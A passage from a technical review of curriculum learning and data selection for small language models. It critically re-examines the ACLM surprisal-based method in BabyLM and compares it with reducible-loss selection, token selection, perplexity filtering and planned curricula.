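| GPT-BERT baseline, equal mix of objectives | 57.3 | 13.4 | 35.4 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, mostly left-to-right | 56.7 | 17.4 | 37.1 |
| GPT-2 baseline | 49.1 | 19.8 | 34.5 |

ACLM scores seven points below the most similar baseline on language tasks and eight points above it on human-likeness. The human-likeness lead depends heavily on one test. Fysikoudi and colleagues' published scores for this model are consistent with averaging four human-likeness tests, three of which have scores close to zero. The model scored 79 on the fourth, which measures whether a model turns invented adjectives into nouns the way people do, such as whether it prefers "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity". Their ordinary GPT-BERT and the ACLM model with matching settings both scored 73 on this test.

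The official baselines also show that the team's own ordinary models were weak. The ordinary 1:1 model averaged about 47 across the six language tests, ten points below the official GPT-BERT with the same mix of objectives. The official model was trained with 9,914 parameter updates. Fysikoudi and colleagues list 149 training steps for their best ACLM model, each combining 16 to 23 batches. If that covers the whole run, the model had less than 2% as many updates, although each one drew on more text. The 2025 comparison may therefore share the main defect of the 2024 one, that both sides were undertrained.

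Charpentier and colleagues still praise ACLM in an appendix summarising the year's submissions. They group it with an influence-based method and write that such model-driven selection was substantially more effective than orders designed by people. They attribute the gains to training on text of similar difficulty together, which they say makes learning more stable. Neither the matched pairs nor the organisers' own table supports the claimed gains for ACLM. Bazin and colleagues cite the organisers and repeat the claim that model-driven strategies have a substantial impact, so a favourable verdict on ACLM is now being repeated with little evidence.

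### Does ACLM learn faster?

A training method that reaches the same final performance as another could still be useful if it got there sooner. Fysikoudi and colleagues report that their models typically improved quickly, often within the first 20 to 50 million tokens, and then stopped improving. BLiMP scores, however, rose gradually throughout training, from 49.3% to 56.5% in their best model. They suggest stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a model from fitting its training text too closely) to get past the plateau.

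They give no matching curve for an ordinary GPT-BERT. Ordinary training also usually makes fast early progress and then plateaus, so these curves are not evidence that ACLM speeds up learning.

In one setting, with a 1:7 ratio and the 6,000-token vocabulary, the entity tracking score reached 41.8% after 20 million tokens but fell to 13.4% by the end of training. Models with a 1:1 ratio were more stable and typically lost only around 5%. Fysikoudi and colleagues think this may be because those models effectively trained for longer and took in less new information with each update.

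The early peak in entity tracking more likely came from a crude preference that happened to match the right answers than from a skill that later text overwrote. A tiny model that is still close to guessing on basic grammar is unlikely to have learned to follow objects between boxes. The wrong options in this test include the earlier contents of the same box and the contents of a neighbouring one. A model that has learned to expect words it has just read might favour those options, which would push its score below 20%. The ordinary 1:7 model also ended at 12.6%. Charpentier and colleagues saw entity tracking start high, drop and then recover in many entries unrelated to ACLM, though the pattern was less clear in the 10-million-word track.

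### An order that mirrors what depends on what?

To explain their 2024 gains, Hong and colleagues suggested that some abilities may depend on others, as understanding a story about a lost key depends on knowing what "lost" means. If ACLM happens to pick text in an order that follows these dependencies, the model would in effect be fine-tuning itself on increasingly complex tasks. They thought this might be why scores rose on EWoK, which tests knowledge of the world, but stayed low on BLiMP, and why scores on GLUE also rose, since some of its tasks require common sense.

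They call this speculation, and the main result it was meant to explain has not held up, but the idea can still be tested. Hong and colleagues say the first step is to look at which text ACLM picks, and in what order, and then ask whether that order matches what a learner needs at each stage. None of the three papers does this. The BabyLM corpus comes from labelled sources, so it would be easy to start by counting how much of each round's selection is children's stories, film subtitles or encyclopedia text, and checking whether the sequence is similar when ACLM starts from a different random set. If the sequence changes completely from run to run, it can't reflect dependencies between abilities.

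The next step would be to record the order from one run and replay it to a new model, while a second new model trains on the same passages, each repeated the same number of times, in shuffled order. Neither would spend any computation on scoring. If the replayed order did better over several repetitions, the order itself would be helping. If the two tied, any advantage of ACLM would have to come from which passages it repeats most. With models of about 31 million parameters, the experiment would take little computation. But the 2025 paper does not include it, and Bazin and colleagues, reviewing BabyLM research in September 2026, cite no later work on ACLM.

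## Is it better to seek the most or the least surprising examples?

The case for seeking surprising text, as ACLM does in its standard form, is that a model gains almost nothing from words it can already predict. When the model gives the correct token a probability of p, a training step pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, and 0.999 at a probability of 1/1024, which is 10 bits of surprisal. The factor can never exceed 1, so a token with 20 bits of surprisal gets hardly more of a push than one with 10.

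In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in larger runs. They studied the Pythia models, which have public snapshots from throughout pretraining, and estimated how far each training passage moved a model toward its final parameters. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the fifth of passages with the highest perplexity accounted for about 25% of this movement in the middle of training, and the fifth with the lowest for about 15%. The shares were about equal early and late in training. Pythia was trained on passages in random order, so the result doesn't show that training on more surprising text would have produced a better model.

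The argument against choosing the most surprising text is that it may be garbage, or too hard for the model at this stage. Phone numbers and scrambled web pages both have high surprisal, but training on them may teach the model nothing that helps with other text. *Data Selection Curriculum for Neural Machine Translation* (Mohiuddin, Koehn and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that ranks sentence pairs by the translation model's confidence and trains on a window in the middle. The model may have nothing left to learn from sentences it already handles confidently, and those with very low confidence may be noise that makes it worse.

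The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because "hard" can mean hard for the current model or hard for any model. In *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, Weinshall (2018) defines an example's ideal difficulty as the loss that the best possible model would still have on it. For two simple problems, linear regression and a basic two-way classifier, Weinshall proved that training converges faster on examples with low ideal difficulty and, among examples of equal ideal difficulty, on those where the current model's loss is higher. The most useful passage is then one that the current model predicts badly and a better model would predict well, which is close to what later work calls reducible loss. A program that has only the current model's surprisal can't tell such a passage from noise.

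It isn't clear that the theorem carries over to language models. Nishida and colleagues took their perplexities from a fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, so these scores are closer to ideal difficulty than to current loss. Even so, the harder text changed the model more in mid-training.

### What the switch changes in ACLM

In ACLM, switching from maximum to minimum surprisal changes only the choice of query, which then brings in different neighbours from the pool. In the earlier example, the maximum rule picked "The dog yodelled" (1, 3, 10) as the query. The minimum rule would pick "She went home" (3, 2, 1), and the distances to the four pool sentences would change as follows.

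| Pool sentence | Average surprisal | Distance from maximum query | Distance from minimum query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse abseiled | 5.33 | 1.4 | 10.4 |
| My uncle genuflected | 5.67 | 2.2 | 11.1 |
| Most ships leak | 4.67 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Dogs sometimes yodel | 8.00 | 9.2 | 10.5 |

When selecting two sentences, the minimum rule selects "Most ships leak" and "The nurse abseiled". The maximum rule also selects "The nurse abseiled", and neither rule selects the sentence with the highest average.

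In a large pool the two rules would overlap less, but they still wouldn't be exact opposites. Surprisal can't go below zero, so a query with very low surprisal on every token has mostly easy neighbours. The most surprising passage in the active set is likely to be an outlier, and most of the 50,000 sentences nearest to it will be less extreme. In the 2023 version, a sentence with low surprisal under RoBERTa could also have a rough trigram profile, and so bring in text with high surprisal under RoBERTa.

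### The 2023 test of maximum, minimum and random

Hong and colleagues compared runs that used the most surprising sentence or the least surprising sentence as the query, with a random query as the control. The run with the most surprising query ended close to the random one, but the run with the least surprising query had a clearly lower loss on held-out text, which they at first found counter-intuitive. They suggest that the least surprising query brings in sentences that are more informative overall, and that the most surprising one brings in sentences that are too unusual. They cite Mohiuddin and colleagues in support, though that argument counts against very easy text as much as against very hard text.

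The grammar tests gave the opposite result. Hong and colleagues plotted the maximum and minimum runs on 17 tests, and the minimum run did worse on many of them. The two exceptions were a test of whether an answer fits its question and island effects, where the maximum run's accuracy had been falling anyway. They conclude that seeking high surprisal helps with grammar. But the plots leave out the random-query run, so the minimum query may have hurt and the maximum query may not have helped.

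In 2024, Hong and colleagues wrote that reversing the criterion had caused "a significant delay in result convergence", but they didn't mention the lower loss. In the 2023 experiments, which had one run per setting, the minimum query did worse on many grammar tests but predicted held-out text better. "Delay" might describe the grammar scores, but it doesn't describe the loss. The loss curves are also a poor guide to learning speed because they are plotted against hours of computing time rather than words of training text, so a faster machine would make the model appear to learn faster.

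All of these models were also weak. Their held-out losses are roughly 5.5 to 7, which in natural logarithms means a perplexity of about 250 to 1,100. A model that predicted words only from their overall frequency would probably score about the same, so a drop in loss may mean only that the model estimates word frequencies better.

### Why a lower loss need not mean better grammar

A model's loss can fall while its BLiMP score gets worse, because BLiMP tests whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Suppose a model gives "annoy" a probability of 0.004 after "The cats" and gives "annoys" 0.002. After more training, "annoy" has risen to 0.008 and "annoys" to 0.010. The surprisal of the correct word has fallen from about 8 bits to 7, so the loss on that word has improved. But if the rest of the sentence is equally likely either way, the model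 now gives "The cats annoys Tim" the higher probability and gets this pair wrong.

Averaging makes this worse, because few tokens in a text depend on a difficult point of grammar. Suppose 20 tokens in 1,000 do. A model that improves by 0.1 bits on each of the other 980 tokens and gets worse by 1 bit on each of those 20 still lowers its total surprisal by 78 bits. A curriculum that starts with short, common phrases could plausibly have this effect, which would fit what happened to the minimum run in 2023.

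Larger comparisons of models have found the same gap. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) used 34 sets of grammar tests and found a substantial mismatch between perplexity and grammar scores across the architectures and corpus sizes it compared. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) ran a controlled comparison of transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, an older kind of network. The transformers reached better perplexity but were worse at generalising grammatical patterns.

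Grammar scores can also differ widely between similar models. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021), two RoBERTa models with the same 100-million-word training budget differed by 15 points on a syntax benchmark, and the better one scored higher than every model trained on a billion words. The 2023 comparison of queries has only one run per side, so chance could account for much of the difference in grammar scores.

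Loss is also an imperfect guide to performance on downstream tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) describes pairs of models with the same architecture and pretraining loss, one of which does better on downstream tasks. Longer training tends to favour the kind of model that transfers well, even when the loss has almost stopped falling. Two training orders could therefore reach the same loss but produce models of different quality, so a comparison of maximum and minimum surprisal needs to include tests of grammar and downstream tasks as well as loss.

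### The 2025 runs

Fysikoudi and colleagues repeated the minimum query on GPT-BERT in two settings, both with a 1:1 mix of objectives, and each setting has a matching maximum run. They scored each model on the zero-shot tests with masked prediction and with left-to-right prediction, and the table gives the scores in that order.

| Setting | Query | GLUE | BLiMP | Entity tracking | Invented adjectives |
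|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000-token vocabulary, batches of 64 | Maximum | 62.5 | 56.5 / 56.1 | 25.5 / 32.9 | 64 / 70 |
| 4,000-token vocabulary, batches of 64 | Minimum | 61.2 | 54.3 / 53.8 | 40.9 / 40.9 | 56 / 62 |
| 6,000-token vocabulary, batches of 256 | Maximum | 61.5 | 54.6 / 55.3 | 36.0 / 33.5 | 79 / 79 |
| 6,000-token vocabulary, batches of 256 | Minimum | 61.2 | 55.3 / 57.3 | 35.3 / 36.7 | 72 / 74 |

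The maximum query scores higher than the minimum query on GLUE, by 1.3 points in one setting and 0.3 in the other. The smaller gap is well within the error from test size alone, and the larger gap is about equal to that error. About three quarters of the larger gap comes from one reading-comprehension task, where the maximum model scored 65.7 and the minimum model 59.1. Other maximum runs scored from 58.8 to 66.4 on that task, so the minimum model's score is within their range.

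Seeking the most surprising examples scores about two points higher on BLiMP than seeking the least surprising ones with the smaller vocabulary, but 0.7 to 2.0 points lower with the larger one. The settings also differ in batch size, so even if the reversal is real, vocabulary size may not be the cause.

The minimum query's best result is 40.9% on entity tracking with the smaller vocabulary, against 25.5% or 32.9% for the maximum query. With the larger vocabulary the two are about equal. The 40.9% is doubtful because it is far above 29.4%, the highest score among the top ten leaderboard entries, and the same model gets only 54% on BLiMP. Its score is also identical in both modes. The model may simply favor one kind of answer, which may also explain the early peak in the 1:7 setting.

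The maximum query leads most consistently on the test with invented adjectives, by 5 to 8 points in every comparison. But the two scoring modes use the same trained model, so there are only two independent pairs, and these would agree by chance half the time. Fysikoudi and colleagues list the minimum runs without discussing them. There is also no matching random-query run or ordinary GPT-BERT, so even a clear winner might be no better than random order.

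### Ordering by surprisal in fine-tuning

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, compared the two directions much more cleanly, but in fine-tuning. They trained three openly available base models for three epochs on 20,000 mathematics problems with worked answers. Before training, they sorted the problems by each model's surprisal, from low to high or from high to low, and compared both orders with a random shuffle. All three orders used the same problems and training budget.

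Their surprisal score for a problem is the average perplexity of 20 answers the model writes itself, not of the worked answers it is about to train on. A low score means that the model is sure of its answer, which may still be wrong.

They then tested each model on 512 problems from each of five collections. Averaging the five accuracies gives the following.

| Base model | Shuffled | Low to high surprisal | High to low surprisal |
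|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 47.0 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.7 | 47.8 | 49.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 50.5 | 52.5 | 48.4 |

Training on the least surprising problems first beat training on the most surprising first in 11 of the 15 comparisons, including all ten for Gemma and Llama. Mistral did better with the most surprising problems first in four of its five tests. With 512 problems per test, each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gaps between the two orders for Gemma and Llama (3.2 and 4.0 points) are probably more than sampling noise in the tests, but Mistral's 1.6-point gap may not be. Starting with the least surprising problems beat shuffling in only 10 of 15 comparisons, so much of its lead over the reverse order comes from the reverse order doing badly.

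Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment with the problems sorted only into three broad tiers and shuffled within each. Starting with low surprisal did better in 9 comparisons, worse in 5 and equally well in one. They also trained Llama on one tier at a time, using a related measure based on how spread out the model's predictions are. The middle tier gave most of the gains, which is consistent with the translation work.

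These results are weak evidence about ACLM because fine-tuning starts with a trained model and pretraining does not. Llama had already learned grammar and a good deal of mathematics before its first fine-tuning problem, so its surprisal was informative from the start. A model beginning pretraining has uninformative surprisals and must learn everything from the text it gets. The mathematics problems were also curated, while pretraining text usually contains a good deal of junk among its most surprising examples. Skipping easy sentences also does less harm in fine-tuning, because the model has already learned them in pretraining.

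Even within fine-tuning, the best direction depends on the task. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, compared easy-to-hard order, random order and a mixture of the two on a small model, using difficulty measures such as the number of blank cells in a Sudoku. Easy-to-hard order worked best on Sudoku (20.5% against 16.4% for random), the mixture on mathematics problems, and random order on writing code. They attribute the differences to transfer between levels of difficulty, estimating how much a training step on hard examples lowers the loss on easy ones, relative to a step on the easy ones themselves. This ratio was high on Sudoku, so a model that had moved on to hard puzzles kept improving on easy ones. It was much lower on the other two tasks, where the model needed to return to easier examples.

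### The same question in pretraining

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) directly compares the two directions. A model with 31 million parameters scored lower through most of training when its text was ordered from hardest to easiest than when it was ordered from easiest to hardest, though the paper did not use surprisal to measure difficulty.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) did sort by surprisal, but only from low to high. Zhang and colleagues used a pretrained model to score 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained a 500-million-parameter model on the sorted text. Early in training, it did better than a model trained on shuffled text, but its performance dropped noticeably in the later phases, when only high-perplexity text remained. They suspect that this text is often noisy as well as difficult. The sorting itself could also have caused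 the drop, since a model that finishes training on only unusual text may get worse at predicting ordinary text.

They also tried a gentler schedule, which divides a large pool of text into ten groups by perplexity and takes less from each harder group. The easiest group supplies 26% of the training text and the hardest about 0.3%. This schedule gave the best perplexity of those that went from easy to hard. It worked largely by leaving out the most surprising text, so it filters the text as well as ordering it.

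## How can a learner tell useful surprise from noise?

A token can have high surprisal because the model has not yet learned to predict it, or because no model could. Consider "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou" and "The winning ticket was number 4817". Both endings have high surprisal early in training. Seeing the fact a few more times can bring the surprisal of "Ouagadougou" close to zero. The ticket number never gets easier to predict, because each digit is equally likely to be any of ten and so has a surprisal of log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, even under a perfect model. Statisticians use "epistemic" for uncertainty that more data can remove and "aleatoric" for uncertainty that no data can remove.

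The current model's surprisal alone can't separate the two. One way out is to measure the same text with another model.

### Subtracting the loss that training can't remove

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues worked out this idea in 2022, mainly for image classifiers. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, they train a small reference model on held-out data, meaning data that the main model does not train on. The reducible loss of an example is then

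reducible loss = current model's loss − reference model's loss.

The reference model's loss estimates how hard an example remains for a model that has learned from similar data. The losses in the made-up cases below are averages per token.

| Text | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A garbled line | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| A clean sentence the model has not learned | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
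| A cookie notice the model knows well | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Choosing by highest surprisal selects the garbled line, and choosing by lowest surprisal selects the cookie notice. Only reducible loss selects the clean sentence.

The reference model must not have trained on the text it scores. If it had seen the garbled line many times, it might have memorised the line, with a loss of perhaps 1.0. The line's reducible loss would then be 8.0, and it would rank first. The first version of ACLM had a second model, the trigram counter, but it counted phrases in the same corpus it scored, so subtracting its surprisals from RoBERTa's would have made one-off oddities look highly learnable.

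The subtraction looks like a rule of thumb, but Mindermann and colleagues derive it from a goal. Suppose the model has trained on data D, and the aim is to find the example e that would most improve its predictions of the held-out data H. Bayes' rule gives

log P(H | D, e) − log P(H | D) = log P(e | D, H) − log P(e | D).

The left side is how much training on e improves predictions of the held-out data. Measuring it directly would mean training on each candidate separately. The right side is the current model's loss on e minus the loss of a model that has also trained on H. An example helps predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data helps predict the example.

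The equation holds for an ideal Bayesian learner, but the practical method takes shortcuts. It uses ordinary training instead of Bayesian updating, and its reference model learns only from H and can be much smaller than the main model. On an easy task with handwritten digits, Mindermann and colleagues compared the rankings from the full calculation and from the method with all the shortcuts. The rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order, so the shortcuts lose much of the original ranking.

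Their method, RHO-LOSS, is a form of online selection. At each step, the program draws a large random batch, computes the reducible loss of every example in it, and trains on the tenth with the highest values. The table gives final accuracies for sorting small photographs into ten classes, both with correct labels and with 10% of the labels deliberately corrupted.

| Examples chosen by | Correct labels | 10% wrong labels |
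|---|---|---|
| Random order | 87% | 85% |
| Highest loss | 90% | 28% |
| Highest reducible loss | 91% | 91% |

Choosing the highest-loss examples helped a little when the labels were correct, but it ruined the model when a tenth of them were wrong, because the wrongly labelled photographs kept the highest losses and the program kept choosing them. On a million clothing photographs from the web, whose labels are unreliable, RHO-LOSS reached 69% accuracy in 2 epochs, while training in random order took 30 epochs. The reference model in that experiment was only 62% accurate, so a weak reference can be good enough.

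Reducible loss is also low for outliers. In a mostly English corpus, a sentence in Icelandic is learnable, but the held-out text contains too little Icelandic for the reference model to have learned it. RHO-LOSS will tend to skip the sentence, which is consistent with its goal, since learning Icelandic does little to help predict mostly English text. The choice of held-out data therefore also determines what counts as worth learning. Mindermann and colleagues warn that the method could neglect data about minority groups for this reason, or could favour that data because a model learns the majority's data sooner.

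### Does reducible loss help in pretraining?

The 2022 work tested language only on two small GLUE tasks, in which a pretrained model learned to judge grammar or sentiment. RHO-LOSS ended at 80% accuracy on grammar, against 76% for random order, and at 92% on sentiment, against 90%. Pretraining text has no wrong labels in the usual sense, but a misprint or a ticket number has a similar effect, because the next token can't be worked out from the context.

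*No Train No Gain* (2023) retested RHO-LOSS in pretraining transformer language models. Its main results counted the computation used to score candidates, but not the computation used to train the reference model, which many runs can share. The gains vanished against an ordinary run that reduced its step size on a schedule fitted to the same computing budget. The 2022 experiments mostly measured speed-ups in the number of training steps, and these can disappear when the computation for scoring is counted.

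Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*, avoided the cost by scoring all the text before training began. They worked with a billion-token sample of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the text from each source into two parts, and train a small proxy model (82 million parameters) on one of them.
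2. Score each passage in the other part with an early snapshot of the proxy and with its last few snapshots. The drop in loss between them is the passage's "learnability".
3. Start training the main model (124 million parameters) on random batches from the most learnable half of the passages.
4. Widen the range steadily until it covers all the passages, then continue in random order.

The early snapshot stands in for the main model at the start of training, and the late snapshots stand in for the reference model. The order is based on a model's signals but fixed in advance, so it can't adjust if the main model learns faster than the proxy.

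The curriculum had a lower held-out loss than random order in five of six settings. The best setting reached 3.794 against 3.810, a perplexity of about 44.4 instead of 45.2. All six runs in the reverse order, with the least learnable text first, did worse than random order. These results are consistent evidence for a small effect. Training used only about 330 million tokens, so the model probably also saw more of the text that came early, and part of the gain may come from this selection rather than from the order.

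Fan and Jaggi also report better scores on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The model scored 22.9% with random order, 23.2 to 26.9% with the curriculum, and 24.7 to 26.9% with the reverse order. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. None of these models has clearly learned to answer the questions, so the improvement is not evidence for either order.

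### Should learnable text come first or last?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Curriculum*, also ordered text by a difference between models, but they put the text with the largest difference last. They score each passage with a weak and a strong reference model of 100 million and 700 million parameters:

perplexity difference = (weak model's perplexity − strong model's perplexity) / weak model's perplexity.

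Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so this equals 1 − exp(−d), where d is the weak model's loss minus the strong model's loss. The formula therefore ranks passages in the same order as d. Using the losses from the earlier table, with the current model as the weak one, the garbled line would score 0.39 and the clean sentence 0.95.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that a model early in training resembles a weak model, so it should start with text that a weak model handles about as well as a strong one and move later to text that needs the stronger model. They split the corpus into two halves by the difference in perplexity between the two models and mix the halves in proportions that follow an S-shaped curve. In their best setting, the low-difference half supplies 99% of the text at the start, 92% a quarter of the way through, 50% at the midpoint and 8% at three quarters. The model still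 trains on every passage, so this is a better test of order than most.

Researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens in several orders and averaged each model's accuracy across five tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Order of the text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 53.5 |
| Low to high difference, S-shaped mixture | 54.7 |
| High to low difference, S-shaped mixture | 53.8 |
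| Fully sorted by difference (two directions) | 53.0 and 53.1 |
| Fully sorted by perplexity (two directions) | 46.3 and 46.0 |

Sorting fully by perplexity lowered scores by about seven points, whether low or high perplexity came first. Zhang, Xu and colleagues think that full sorting makes each batch too uniform. If so, keeping the batches mixed matters more than choosing between high and low surprisal. They write that sorting by difference from low to high can beat random order, but both sorted runs have lower averages than the random run.

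The S-shaped schedule's 1.2-point lead over random order is modest. Each average score has a standard error of roughly half a point from the size of the tests, not counting variation between training runs. But all four steepness settings tested for the curve beat random order, by 0.7 to 1.2 points, which makes the lead more credible.

The effect was larger for a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of English and Chinese. Its average over seven tests was 54.9 with the curriculum and 50.8 with random order. Most of the gain came from three exam-style tests, where the score rose from about 27% to about 36%. The other four tests improved by 0.3 to 2.1 points. The random-order model was barely better than guessing on the four-option exam questions, so the model trained with the curriculum may have learned earlier a skill that the other would have picked up with more training.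 Each order was tried in only one run.

Two studies thus rank text by nearly the same quantity and train on it in opposite orders, yet both report beating random order. In both, the high-scoring text comes largely from Wikipedia and general web pages, and code scores low. When Fan and Jaggi ranked the whole corpus at once, without balancing the sources, their curriculum lowered the loss on four sources, including Wikipedia, and raised it on scientific papers, code and a question-and-answer site.

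The results probably conflict largely because they measure success differently. Fan and Jaggi report held-out loss in a short run with a tiny model, where a head start on learnable text directly affects the result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report test accuracy at the end of a long run, and their gains appeared in the second half of training, when high-difference text dominated. They credit much of this to the larger share of Wikipedia and similar sources in that half. A model that finishes on encyclopedia text should do better on exam questions than one that finishes on a random mixture containing a lot of code. If that is the cause, the perplexity difference may mainly identify useful sources, and sorting by source could work about as well.

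### Selecting single tokens

A sentence can contain both learnable and unpredictable tokens, and a score for the whole sentence averages them. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, therefore applied the idea token by token. They first continued pretraining a model of about a billion parameters on mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on 320,000 validation tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of the tokens, dropped markedly for 26%, stayed high for 11%, and rose for 12%.

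In this method, the model reads the whole text, but only some of the tokens count toward the loss. Each token's "excess loss" is the current model's loss on it minus a reference model's loss. The tokens that count are those with the highest excess loss in each batch, the top 60% for the smaller model and the top 70% for a model with 7 billion parameters. In the ticket example, the words "The winning ticket was number" could count while the digits do not. The method selects tokens but leaves the text in its usual order.

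After 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, the small model averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6% for the same model with ordinary training on all tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. On a general mixture of 80 billion tokens, the average gain across 15 tests was 6.8 points.

Filtering out noise is unlikely to explain most of this gain. The reference model trained on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematics, including problems that GPT models wrote. The tokens on which it has a much lower loss than the model being trained are typical of worked mathematics problems, so selecting them steers training toward the kind of text the tests contain. The ordinary comparison models trained only on web pages and did not benefit from the curated set.

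Lin and colleagues also ran the method with a reference model trained on the same web pages as the main model. The average score on six mathematics tests then rose by only 1.5 to 3.3 points, compared with about 23 points when the reference model was trained on curated data. The difference in reference data is the most likely explanation, but it may not account for the whole gap because the two versions also used different formulas to score tokens.

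The method's lead also shrank after the researchers fine-tuned the small models on 69,000 worked solutions. It fell from 23.4 points to 8.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 11.6 to 2.2 on the harder MATH collection. This would make sense if the method had partly taught the style of worked solutions, which the fine-tuning then taught to both models.

### Which part of the perplexity range is worth keeping?

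Many developers have used a simpler filter. They measure perplexity with one reference model, subtract nothing, and keep the text that falls in one part of the range. Studies disagree on which part to keep.

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) got the best results by training new models on text of middling surprisal, as scored by a fully trained model with 52 billion parameters. Keeping the middle 50% of the text lowered perplexity on test text by 0.97% compared with training on all of it, and keeping only the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Both improvements are tiny, but the second came from less than a third of the data. Two more elaborate scores, one of which measured how strongly a model had memorised each passage, did no better than discarding text at random.

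*Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) describes a method that keeps the examples with the lowest perplexity, as measured by a model built from counts of sequences of up to five tokens in web pages. The method sets aside the most surprising examples as potentially noisy, and they must pass a separate quality check before annotators see them.

In *Perplexed by Perplexity* (2024), Ankner and colleagues used a small neural model to score text by perplexity, and the best range to train on depended on the corpus. It was the high end for the Pile, a curated mixture of sources, and the middle for Dolma, which is mostly web pages.

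Differences in the reference model, the amount of noise and the supply of text can plausibly account for most of the disagreement:

- **Reference model.** A five-token model finds any unusual phrasing surprising, including good writing, so its scores say little about what a large model could learn. A model with 52 billion parameters predicts most good text fairly well, and what it finds extremely easy is often boilerplate or repetition. Both ends of its range are then poor choices.
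- **Noise.** In a raw web corpus, the most surprising documents include scrambled pages and lists of part numbers. In a corpus that people have already cleaned, they are more likely to be difficult but meaningful text, and it makes sense to keep them.
- **Supply.** When there is far more text than computing time, discarding the doubtful half costs little. When people must label each example, a garbled one wastes their wages, which favours caution. A BabyLM model has little text to spare, so every filtered passage is a real loss unless something better replaces it.

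No single experiment varies all three, so this explanation is partly inference. It predicts that choosing high-surprisal text will work better on cleaner corpora, and a recent set of large runs offers a rough test.

### Training on the highest-loss text in 2026

*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a selection method that estimates how much training on each candidate sequence would improve predictions on a target set. One baseline, HIGH-PPL, trains at each step on the candidates with the highest loss under the current model. The ACLM papers never compared their profile search with this simple rule.

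All the runs trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 30 billion tokens. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters and GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion, and the researchers used two optimisation algorithms, Muon and AdamW. FineWeb is a large web corpus, and FineWeb-Edu is the part a classifier rated as educational. The scores are average accuracies on ten tests.

| Corpus | Model | Random | HIGH-PPL | Difference |
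|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Large, Muon | 39.72 | 39.06 | −0.66 |
| FineWeb | Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 38.94 | −0.35 |
| FineWeb | XL, Muon | 40.29 | 39.82 | −0.47 |
| FineWeb | XL, AdamW | 40.36 | 40.40 | +0.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu, best-rated part | Large, Muon | 41.28 | 41.27 | −0.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu, best-rated part | XL, Muon | 41.92 | 42.27 | +0.35 |

The paper lists 40.02 as the HIGH-PPL average for XL with AdamW, but the ten scores in that row average 40.40, so the run was level with random order. On FineWeb, HIGH-PPL scored below random order three times and tied once. On the cleaner FineWeb-Edu, it tied once and won once. This fits the idea that surprise is a better guide when there is less noise, but the gaps are small, and these models score close to chance on three of the ten tests.

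HIGH-PPL looks better by other measures. On six further tests, including reading comprehension and story endings, GPT-2 XL averaged 38.90 when trained with HIGH-PPL and 38.09 when trained in random order. HIGH-PPL also predicted held-out text from ten subject areas better than random order in three of four settings and equally well in the other. For GPT-2 XL on FineWeb, the loss was 3.28 against 3.37. (The paper labels these figures as perplexities, but they are evidently logarithms.) As in the 2023 ACLM runs with the least surprising query, a lower loss did not lead to higher scores on the main tests. Training on the most surprising text at this scale wasn't disastrous, but it didn't reliably improve the model, and the comparison doesn't count the computation spent on scoring candidates.

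Most of the progress in choosing pretraining text has come from judging its quality. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes how FineWeb-Edu's developers had a large chat model rate sample pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Filtering with the classifier reduced 1.3 trillion tokens to 280 billion and improved MMLU scores by 12% over unfiltered text. The classifier can reject garbled lines and cookie notices without measuring the loss on them, but it doesn't account for what the model has already learned. In the same four FineWeb settings where HIGH-PPL lost or tied, text that this classifier selected beat random selection every time, by 0.07 to 0.95 points.

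## Do orders planned in advance help?

A planned curriculum takes far less compute than ACLM because the developer scores the text once, without running the model being trained over the pool. But the developer has to decide beforehand what counts as easy, and the order can't adapt if that guess is wrong. Researchers have tested the idea on language since the early 1990s, first with small recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a memory of earlier words.

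### Starting small

In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language resembling English. Some sentences were simple, like "boys chase dogs". Others had a clause between the noun and its verb, like "boys who the girl sees chase dogs", where "chase" must agree with "boys". The network failed to learn the language when Elman gave it the full mixture from the start. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and added more complex ones in phases. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he restricted its memory to a few words at first and then extended it.

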